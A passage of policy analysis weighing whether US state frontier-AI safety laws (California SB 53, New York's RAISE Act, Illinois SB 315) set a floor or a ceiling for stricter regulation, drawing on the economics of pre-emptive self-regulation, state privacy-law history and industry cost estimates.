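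The experience of 2026 gives the claim mixed support. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts on changes to the law. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that one proposed change would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that the existing definition does not clearly cover the attack, so the state's reporting rule could apparently miss the event that did most to persuade the state to seek more evidence.

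That same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do or whether companies were keeping their commitments. Encode AI, one of the three organisations that sponsored SB 53, signed the letter. The groups asked for mandatory independent audits, safety standards set by government, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. Such letters are meant to alarm, and SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months, with California's first annual summary of incidents not due until 2027. Even so, one of the law's own sponsors thought disclosure had not yet given the public the information it needed. Encode AI still argued for stricter rules, as the floor view would predict, but it did so because of that missing information.

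### Trained agencies

Supporters make the claim about agencies less explicitly than the others, but they imply it when they praise the new offices and reporting channels. A government that has never handled a report from an AI developer would struggle to license a model or check an audit. If officials spend a few years reading risk summaries and sorting incidents, the state will have people who can run a stricter system when legislators create one. For this to happen, the agencies must hire and keep technical staff, receive enough material to learn from, and have some influence over later rules.

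California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The online commentary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that receiving summaries of internal risk suddenly makes the office "an important governing body for frontier AI". The objection is that SB 53 gives it little chance to govern. Serious incidents should be rare, and the office has no power to inspect developers or test models, so its staff could become good at filing reports without learning to judge them.

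The better reply is that New York's new office has both the means and a reason to build expertise, because it has its own budget and rulemaking power and must publish an annual report on AI safety. Gounardes's release presented the office as one of the main improvements on California's law. But the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so nobody has seen the office at work. In California, Chen's move from the Carnegie report's writing group to the Office of Emergency Services shows that the agency can recruit people who know the subject, and Newsom's September order gave the agency a consulting role in the expert review. These are modest signs in the claim's favor.

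### A text to copy and extend

Singer and Phillips-Robins predicted in October 2025 that SB 53 could become a blueprint, since many states wait for another to set a precedent and then adapt its bill. They thought it might help the RAISE Act, because supporters could argue that New York should "at least match" California. Copying produces a floor in this sense only if later states add to the text and the additions survive negotiation.

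SB 53's text has spread to other states. Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks. Some of these measures go further than California's law. Illinois requires audits, and a Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan proposed them.

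New York is a harder case for this view. Its legislature had already passed a stronger bill when, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with that of California's weaker law. Axios found that technology lobbyists had asked for changes in the same direction, arguing that companies need uniform rules. California's law thus helped weaken New York's bill, the opposite of what Singer and Phillips-Robins had hoped. Supporters can answer that the sponsors then negotiated additions, including the 72-hour deadline and the new office, so the result still exceeds California's law. Both accounts are accurate, because New York raised the standard relative to SB 53 but lowered it relative to its own earlier bill.

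Congress could also apply the state laws' duties nationwide while barring states from adding to them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft whose rules for large developers appear to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

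California has done the most to extend its own law. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for outside bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. In November Newsom's experts recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Even OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" that August and asked the state to strengthen it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

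All this followed a summer of alarming incidents, which might have led California to act even without SB 53. But the law did make some of the proposed changes simpler to draft. Two of the four changes in Newsom's order build directly on the law. One would have independent bodies verify the frameworks and reports that companies already file, and the other would update the law's definition of an incident. SB 53 contributed less to the other two, auditors placed inside the laboratories and a kill switch. California's legislature had passed both annual audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, before the state had any transparency law.

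## The case that the laws are a ceiling

A year after passing SB 1047, California's legislature passed SB 53, a much weaker law. Critics fear that no stronger law will follow. They argue that SB 53 gave AI companies most of what they wanted, and that a strong law is harder to pass once a weak one is in place.

### What the companies got

The first complaint, that the law was written to suit the industry, appears in the headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta, which, unlike Anthropic, had not endorsed the bill, told KQED that the law was "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. The late amendments had weakened the bill by then.

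Those amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts had covered board members, corporate officers and contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said companies wanted a lower risk of bad publicity, and in the newspaper's account, the narrowing gave them that. Gandhi's group sponsored the bill, so he had no reason to make it look weak.

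Hamid Ekbia, who directs the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute at Syracuse University, objected that the law relies on whistleblowers when it should hold companies accountable, according to *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025). The amendments strengthen his objection, because if a state learns of violations mainly from insiders, it can enforce the law only as well as it protects them.

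The leading developers also gave up little, since they already did much of what the law requires. In the critics' view, a company that already publishes a safety framework and model cards gains a valuable argument with little extra effort, because it can now tell the public that the state regulates its most dangerous work.

None of this yet shows that SB 53 prevents stronger rules. A law can stay weak simply because nobody has the votes for more. The most direct statement of the displacement claim came in December 2025, when Governor Hochul was proposing to replace New York's stronger bill with California's text. An anonymous source told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now "suddenly become the ceiling". For that to be true of legislatures in general, a weak law must somehow make a strong one less likely.

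### How a small improvement can block a larger one

Economists have described such a mechanism for pollution. The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation explains why a company might clean up before any law requires it to, to keep the law from passing. (Pre-emption here means forestalling a rule, not federal law displacing state law.) The standard model comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in a journal in 2000).

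The model has three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and they cannot reverse this choice later. Next, consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise for a stricter rule. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care, and agree on what to ask for. If they organise, consumers and firms both spend money on lobbying, and the government orders a further cut whose size depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules resulted.

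Call the voluntary cut *z* and a consumer's share of the organising cost *f*. Let *U(z)* be how well off the consumer is if nobody fights and pollution stays at the level the firms chose. Let *V(z)* be how well off she is after a political fight that began from that level, once she has paid for lobbying but before she pays *f*. Consumers stay out of politics when

*U(z) ≥ V(z) − f*

As the firms cut pollution further, both sides of this inequality usually rise, but the left side rises faster. Consumers get the full benefit of each extra bit of voluntary abatement if they don't fight, but if they do, some of it only replaces what the government would have ordered anyway. At some value of *z*, fighting therefore stops being worthwhile for consumers, and the firms have no reason to cut further. The firms will cut that much as long as it leaves them with more profit than doing nothing and fighting.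 The air may end up dirtier than it would have been under a law, because the firms only have to match what consumers would have gained after paying for the fight.

How much the firms offer depends on how easily the public can organise. If organising is so hard that consumers would never do it, the firms offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call these consumers "blockaded". As organising gets easier, the firms have to offer more. If it gets very easy, offering enough to stop consumers from organising may cost the firms more than fighting them, and the firms may stop offering anything.

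Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, later gave a plainer account in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). He wrote that when an industry coordinates to regulate itself, it can convince politicians and the public that the worst problems are solved and that they should focus on other issues. His example was Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical makers set up after a toxic release from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. One of its main aims was to forestall heavier government intervention. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

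The model contains no weak law, so applying it to SB 53 takes an extra step. The closest match to the model's voluntary pollution cut is a company's safety framework, and these frameworks did not stop California or New York from legislating. But a voluntary cut deters consumers in the model only because firms cannot reverse it, whereas companies could abandon their frameworks at any time. A transparency law makes the frameworks harder to abandon while leaving most of their content to the companies, so it might forestall stricter rules more effectively than the frameworks could alone. This is probably the critics' best theoretical argument, though the economists did not make it.

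### A worked example

The decision also passes from consumers to legislators, who must judge whether another AI bill is worth their limited time and political capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 10 points to a legislature and that passing it uses up 8 points' worth of floor time, favours and donor goodwill. The legislature would pass it if there were no law already. But if a weak law already provides 7 of those 10 points, the strict law would add only 3, and the legislature would not pass it.

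| Situation | Worth of the strict law | Worth of the weak law already in place | What the strict law adds | Cost of passing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier law | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Passes |
| Weak law came first | 10 | 7 | 3 | 8 | Fails |
| Weak law's institutions make the strict law easier to pass | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| An accident makes the strict law more valuable | 18 | 7 | 11 | 8 | Passes |
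| Strict law was too costly from the start | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Fails |

In the second row, every legislator can believe that the strict law would be an improvement and still vote to spend the session on housing, without being corrupt or mistaken.

A weak law worth less than 7 could also block the strict law. The strict law started with a margin of only 2 points, so any earlier law worth more than 2 would block it. A law worth 3 could therefore deprive the public of a law worth 10. Strict laws that would have barely passed are the easiest to forestall, and strict laws on a powerful industry seldom pass easily.

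Legislators also act on what they believe the weak law is worth. A transparency law that seems to be worth 7 but delivers only 1 still blocks the strict law until someone notices. In the economists' model, consumers can see exactly how much pollution firms have cut. Legislators can see much less of what AI developers do, and they may not be able to judge the developers' safety frameworks and risk summaries.

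The third and fourth rows show how a strict law could still pass. Trained agencies could lower the cost of such a law, as supporters of the floor view expect. An accident raises the value of strict rules, and it may also lower legislators' opinion of the law that failed to prevent it.

The last row may best describe California. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so supporters of a strict law apparently lacked the political strength to enact one, and SB 53 had no stricter law to forestall. Ekbia implied the same by calling SB 53 "perhaps the best that we could hope for." If that is right, Californians gained whatever benefits SB 53 provides without losing a stricter law.

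But the difficulty of passing a law can change. SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it, and he will leave office. If his successor is willing to sign a strict bill, the difficulty might fall from 12 to 8, and SB 53 would then count against the bill for the first time. The veto is good evidence that SB 53 displaced nothing in 2025, the year it passed, but much weaker evidence about later years.

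### Where the theory is awkward for the critics

The pollution model supports the ceiling view on one point and undercuts it on others. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, consumers who accept voluntary pollution cuts instead of lobbying for regulation end up better off than if they had lobbied against an industry that had made no cuts. The conditions mainly concern how much one side's lobbying changes the effectiveness of the other's. Voluntary cuts strengthen the consumers' starting position, so if they still choose not to lobby, they must prefer what they already have.

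The same thing can happen in the invented example. The strict law is worth 10 but takes 8 in political capital to pass, for a net gain of 2. If the weak law is worth 7 and took 3 to pass, its net gain is 4. Critics can fairly answer that legislators and campaigners supply most of the political capital, whereas everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who might die in an engineered pandemic cares about the 3 points of benefit lost under the weak law, not about the political capital legislators saved.

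Lyon also wrote in the Cato Institute article that citizens can use the political resources they have saved to demand further controls, and may get stronger ones by building on what industry has already done. His example was chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A 1987 treaty required a 50 percent cut in production. DuPont, the largest producer, then volunteered to stop making them, and by June 1990 governments had changed the treaty to require a complete phase-out. DuPont had shown that substitutes were feasible, and it stood to profit because it led in making them. A developer that publishes thorough safety tests might likewise show legislators that they could require such tests of every developer at reasonable cost.

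The economists' evidence concerns a disclosure law. From 1987 the federal government required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals, and published the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of those chemicals whose release no law limited at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation group members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. They argue that the published figures made it easier for citizens to organise, so firms saw a greater threat of regulation and cleaned up to avoid it. They could not test this directly, because nobody had collected the data before 1987.

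If that explanation is right, a disclosure law made stricter rules a more credible threat, the opposite of what the ceiling view predicts. How far this applies to AI depends on what companies disclose. The toxics inventory let a resident compare the local factory's releases of a chemical with the previous year's or with another factory's. SB 53 prescribes no common format or set of tests, so few people outside the field could make a similar comparison between two developers. A law requiring comparable results would be more likely to have the effect the inventory did.

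Another of Lyon's arguments, about the period before a weak law exists, helps the critics. Governments sometimes respond to the defeat of a strict proposal by offering a mild programme instead. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped its plan for an energy tax after fierce opposition and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. Lyon argued that an industry that expects a mild programme to follow has reason to spend more on defeating the strict proposal. He was writing about programmes that subsidise companies, and SB 53 does not subsidise AI developers. Still, a company that expects a light law after a veto has more reason to seek the veto than one that expects the legislature to return with the same bill.

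### The privacy laws that followed California's

State privacy law gives critics of weak technology laws a real example. California passed broad consumer privacy laws in 2018 and 2020, under pressure from a proposed ballot measure. In 2021 Virginia became the second state to pass such a law. The Virginia bill's chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, told The Markup that an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft (*Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, 2022). Amazon had raised its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*.

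Virginia's privacy bill passed both chambers within six weeks of its introduction on 20 January 2021, according to Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland's *Laboratories of Capture*. The law let companies track people unless they opted out. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and residents could not sue over violations. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America complained that the bill "cements in place the current system of corporate surveillance" (Consumer Federation of America, *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment*, 2021).

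These state privacy laws most resemble AI transparency laws in their rules on collecting data. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) explains that such laws let a company collect and use personal data as long as its privacy policy discloses this. That adds little to the older rule that companies may not lie to their customers. A critic of SB 53 could describe it similarly, since it mostly requires a developer to publish its own policy and follow it.

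Virginia's text spread quickly. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (April 2021) found that 14 of 20 state proposals used Virginia's framework or a weaker one. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that each time such a bill passed, people held it up as the model to follow instead of California's. Ashkan Soltani, who helped write California's law, thought the weaker bills were meant to show Congress that weaker options existed.

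Connecticut shows how a template can replace a stronger bill. State Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff introduced a bill in 2020 that would have let people sue. It failed, and a new version died in committee in 2021. Legislators then took up a bill adapted from Virginia's text, which The Markup reported passed committee unanimously. The state enacted a law close to the Virginia model in 2022. In Oklahoma, the sponsor of a bill requiring companies to get permission before selling personal data tried to save it by switching to a "Virginia-esque" version, but it died without a hearing in the state senate.

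By February 2024, 14 states had such laws. The Record's *State privacy laws have been crippled by big tech, new report says* (2024) described how two advocacy groups gave half of them failing grades and none an A. In 2026 Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of those groups, told a House subcommittee that industry lobbyists had succeeded with the model in more than twenty states. Her statement, *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, opposed a federal bill that she said would set a standard below the weakest state law and stop states from exceeding it. If Congress passed the bill, years of weak state laws would have helped produce a legal ceiling, a sequence Color of Change had warned of a year earlier.

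Marsden had also defended the law as a floor. He called privacy legislation "an iterative process" in Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk*, with each state improving on the last. Wiener and Bores have much better records of seeking strict rules, but Marsden's example shows that when a sponsor calls a law a first step, that is poor evidence of what will follow.

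Most studies of these laws come from groups that campaign for stronger privacy rules, and tend to treat every weak law as the work of lobbyists. The order of events in Connecticut suggests some caution. Duff's first bill failed in 2020, before Virginia had passed anything, so Virginia's law cannot have caused the failure. Lobbying defeated the strong bill, and Virginia's law then served as the template for the one that passed instead. Without that template, Connecticut might have passed a better law or none at all.

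States have also raised their standards since. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that limits companies to collecting data they reasonably need for the service a customer requested, and it bans the sale of sensitive data. Fitzgerald lists Oregon, Connecticut and Virginia itself among the states that now ban the sale of at least some sensitive data. Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov discovered that lobbyists were urging his state to copy Utah's weaker law while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland, and he held out for a stronger law.

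The limits on enforcement have been harder to change. Only California lets individuals sue under its privacy law, and only over data breaches, according to Color of Change. States have gone beyond the Virginia model on what companies may do with data, but not on who can sue them. The AI laws also leave enforcement of their main duties to the attorney general. If they develop the same way, legislators may add requirements for developers long before they let victims sue over violations.

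### Where the comparison fails

The privacy and AI laws came about differently. Amazon wrote the first draft of Virginia's privacy law, and consumer groups fought it. In California, the author of the AI law SB 53 had tried to pass a much stricter bill the year before. Advocacy groups supported SB 53, including Tech Oversight California, whose director called it "a key victory" in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. Anthropic gave technical help with the drafting, but industry did not initiate the bill.

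The AI companies' opposition to SB 53 is evidence against the ceiling view, because an industry that expected the bill to protect it from stricter laws should have welcomed it. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that the companies opposed the bill as the first step down a slippery slope, which means they said they feared a floor. OpenAI warned lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", after a 1970 California environmental law that looked simple and later led to years of litigation over building projects.

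That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that wants as little regulation as possible could oppose SB 53 in 2025 and still rely on it later. After the veto of SB 1047, such a company could reasonably have thought that no strict law was coming. It would then have gained nothing from a weak law and had reason to oppose one, just as firms in the pollution model clean up nothing when consumers pose no threat of regulation. Once the weak law exists, the company has already paid to comply and can cite the law when arguing against the next bill.

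The most important difference is that SB 53 can benefit people outside the state that passed it. As Lapowsky points out, people in a state without a privacy law have no rights under another state's law, so even a weak copy gives them something. SB 53 puts its duties on developers. When OpenAI publishes a safety framework to comply with California's law, people in Ohio can read it too, and a safeguard added to a model before release usually protects users everywhere. Copying SB 53 in another state mainly lets a second attorney general punish violations. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a copy and vetoing it.

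This makes the copying strategy much less useful to the AI industry than it was in privacy. Virginia's law set companies' duties to Virginians, and each copy left another state's residents without a California-style law. But twenty copies of SB 53 would not relieve a developer of any duty that a stricter state imposed. If one state with enough customers requires an audit, as Illinois now does, the same few companies must get one, and it would be hard to limit that audit to the model's use in Illinois.

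A political ceiling on AI rules would therefore have to hold in every large state at once, because strict rules in any one of them would bind companies nationwide. But if legislators in California and New York decided that disclosure was enough, a smaller state would have trouble imposing stronger rules itself, since a developer might threaten to withdraw its models from that state but could hardly withdraw them from both California and New York. A friendly legislature elsewhere, like the one Amazon found in Virginia, cannot protect a company from the strictest state. The company has to persuade the strict state to hold back or persuade Congress to override it.

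## The case for a single uniform standard

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of a handful of companies, most of them based in California, and people in every state will use their models. Supporters of stricter rules welcome that reach, but supporters of a uniform standard ask why one state's legislature should set policy for the whole country, and what it costs companies when several legislatures try to do the same. They would accept a common standard even if it stopped states from going further.

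### One rulebook

Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. On 1 December 2026, he told a Washington panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

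Schruers worried that states would define AI products differently, leaving developers unsure which rules applied to them. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He argued that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

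OpenAI also wants a national standard, but has been willing to pursue it through the states. When it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, it said that California, New York and Illinois "are beginning to create a de facto national framework", the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in a July 2026 client alert. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that "mirror one another" and Congress then turns the common text into federal law. He told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that these Democratic states were going to regulate anyway, and that the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic would both still prefer one federal rule to aligned state laws.

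Lehane also argues that states lack the expertise for some tests. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that these tests need sensitive information and national security knowledge, and are something "a state simply cannot do". For instance, to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which steps actually stop people from building one, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A year later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) added that states should not in effect make national security decisions for everyone else.

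Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposes broad preemption but conceded part of the case for a uniform standard on the same panel as Schruers. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. That is a large concession, because the frontier laws deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill requiring published safety protocols and incident reports, so he evidently does not think states must wait for the federal government.

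The expertise argument is convincing about testing models but much weaker against the duties now in state law. An attorney general doesn't need a security clearance to see that a company has not published a safety framework or that it reported an incident two weeks late. The argument would matter far more if a state tried to decide for itself which models were too dangerous to release. Even then, it would support having the federal government do the testing, but it wouldn't show that states should not require anything else.

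### How high the standard would be

People who support a uniform rule can disagree about how strict it should be. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the panel that Congress should match the strongest protections any state has adopted. He would leave the rest to ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state law only where it clashes with the federal one. States could still add protections under his approach, but the rules would be nearly uniform because there would be little left to add.

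OpenAI's position lies somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal legislation published in June, calls the three state laws a foundation and "not its endpoint". It would require:

- annual independent audits of large developers;
- cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for the weights of unreleased models;
- reports of incidents including unauthorised access to sensitive weights, with no stated condition that someone has been hurt;
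- an evaluation of the most capable models before public release, by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), once the centre has the staff and expertise.

CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks. This framework would be considerably stricter than SB 53, but states could not create a power to stop dangerous releases.

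OpenAI had proposed a much lighter approach in August 2025. Lehane wrote a letter asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. A company could then have satisfied state law by signing an agreement it had negotiated itself.

CCIA has shown less interest in a high standard. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), it asked Illinois's governor to veto the bill, focusing on the "significant practical and implementation concerns" it saw in the audit duty. Lehane, by contrast, lists audits among the three essential elements of a national standard, alongside published safety frameworks and incident reporting. At the December panel, Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and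 suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. That is a reasonable request, but a legislature could meet it and still require the audit.

A standard made of matching state laws might settle at a level the industry likes. According to Politico, Lehane modelled his plan on the technology industry's success in getting near-identical privacy laws through state legislatures. Critics of SB 53 cite that history as a warning. Lehane has also cautioned states against "policy creep" beyond the essential elements. But those elements now include Illinois's audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who has often clashed with OpenAI, told Politico he would have expected the company to push for an Illinois law without them. So the common standard has already risen once, and OpenAI accepted the increase.

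A demanding standard might also suit an established company. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that the change could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes reaching a high uniform standard by the opposite route from Lehane's. It urges other states to go beyond Illinois and define what counts as an adequate safety framework. It predicts that this would create either a patchwork or a de facto national standard, and that either would eventually push Congress to pass a "robust, harmonized law". If that is right, asking states to hold back now would remove one of the main reasons for Congress to act.

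### How far the duties differ

The cost argument depends on how many companies face several sets of rules and how much those rules differ. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies subject to the heavier duties when Newsom signed SB 53, and the small businesses Schruers mentions fall below the revenue threshold. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these laws, though it might pay more if the developer passed on its compliance costs.

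The definitions Schruers worried about are also much the same across states. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and IAPP reports similar ones in the frontier provisions of a 2026 Connecticut law. Law firms that advise developers describe the three main laws as similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized", and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law largely follows the other two, apart from the audit.

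| Duty of a large developer | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | Practice that would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred |
| Report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | One detailed document |
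| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | One audit a year |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who work on safety risks | No provision | Employees, contractors and affiliates | Protect all of them |
| Register with the state | No | Yes | Yes | Separate filings |

Most of the remaining duplication is paperwork. A developer must send the same incident report to several state offices, register in two states, and watch for amendments in all three. These costs are real but probably small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

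The complaint about a patchwork of state laws was stronger in 2025. The original RAISE Act required annual audits and prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), while SB 53 did neither. CCIA compared the two bills at that stage and warned of "a plethora of compliance questions". New York later switched to California's text, which removed most of the differences behind the warning.

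The trade associations' objections also went beyond inconsistency. In June 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier safety law, Hedger (2025) argued on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, that the RAISE Act would contribute to a "harmful patchwork" and that it misplaced liability on developers. CCIA (2025) likewise objected to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. A uniform national law with the same liability rule would not have answered these objections to liability.

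### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, claims that preempting state AI regulation would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracting. Wagener assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use in professional services firms by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent gain. He expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and 3 percent of that is $39 billion.

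The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He phases the gain in year by year, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion over the decade, and takes 17.3 percent of that total, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects.

This calculation counts AI's entire expected contribution to the economy as a benefit of preemption. The $561 billion is right only if AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if the states kept their laws. Wagener himself claims only that state regulation would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. If preemption instead increased the Penn Wharton gain by 20 percent, the figure he assumes for contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. He gives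 no evidence for the 20 percent assumption.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The contracting part then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because Wagener used a lower productivity figure. The tax part rose from $204 billion to $561 billion after he changed the growth forecast and how he added up the gains. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion rests on the association's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

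The estimate is also about different laws. Wagener counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using data last updated on 10 July, before either governor had signed a frontier law. His examples are consultants, lawyers and other contractors who might have to certify one AI model for California and another for New York. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place no requirements on a consultancy that uses a frontier model, and neither law requires anyone to build a separate model for a state. Even if the estimate is right for state AI regulation as a whole, it does not give a cost for these two laws.

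The same problem affects a projection cited by Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of its AI law. That law addresses discrimination by algorithms, which the frontier laws do not cover. A relevant estimate would start with what a few developers spend on extra filings, legal advice and audits, and add the cost of any delay to their models.

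### Following the strictest state

The simplest reply to the cost argument is that a company can meet the strictest state's rule everywhere. Crowell & Moring advises developers to do this, with a "single integrated program" for California, New York and Illinois and an incident process built around the shortest deadline. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. A document that covers both of those can probably cover the New York and Illinois rules too.

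The reply works when rules differ in strictness, but not when they contradict each other. A company that must report within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another can report everything within 72 hours. But if one state required it to keep users' conversations for five years and another required it to delete them after one, no single practice would comply with both. Schruers's age verification example is closer to this kind of conflict, but it comes from online safety law. The main duties of the three frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

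State laws will become more likely to contradict each other if states move from disclosure to substantive mandates. Two states could require shutdown systems built to different specifications, or have auditors judge the same model against incompatible standards. The argument for uniformity is therefore weaker against the present laws than against the stricter ones that supporters of the floor view hope will follow. Common technical standards would prevent much of this conflict without limiting how strict a state could be. In its June plan, OpenAI asks for audit standards that work across jurisdictions, so that companies would not need a different kind of audit in each.

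If companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, one state is still deciding for the whole country, which is Lehane's complaint. Some people will object to that even if compliance costs nothing extra. But following that rule everywhere costs a company about as much as following an equally strict national rule, so a company that would also oppose the national rule is objecting to how strict it is.

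Fiefia replied that the three-year preemption provision in a House bill, the proposed Frontier AI Act, would leave states unable to respond to new risks as the technology changed. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Wagener's estimate supports him, because it describes publicly available generative AI tools as having arrived only three years earlier and "vastly improved" since. Three years before Fiefia spoke, no state had a frontier safety law, and California's legislature had not yet passed SB 1047.

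Supporters of uniformity can answer that a federal agency able to update its own rules would keep up better than fifty legislatures, many of which meet for only part of the year. OpenAI's plan calls for such institutions and would introduce preemption only once the federal framework was in place. If state rules were barred first, nobody could respond while the agency hired its staff. None of the three panelists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, Butler did not expect a bill to be signed, and Schruers foresaw some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Until Congress acts, companies can have a uniform standard only as long as the large states keep copying one another.

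## How New York's bill was cut back to match California's

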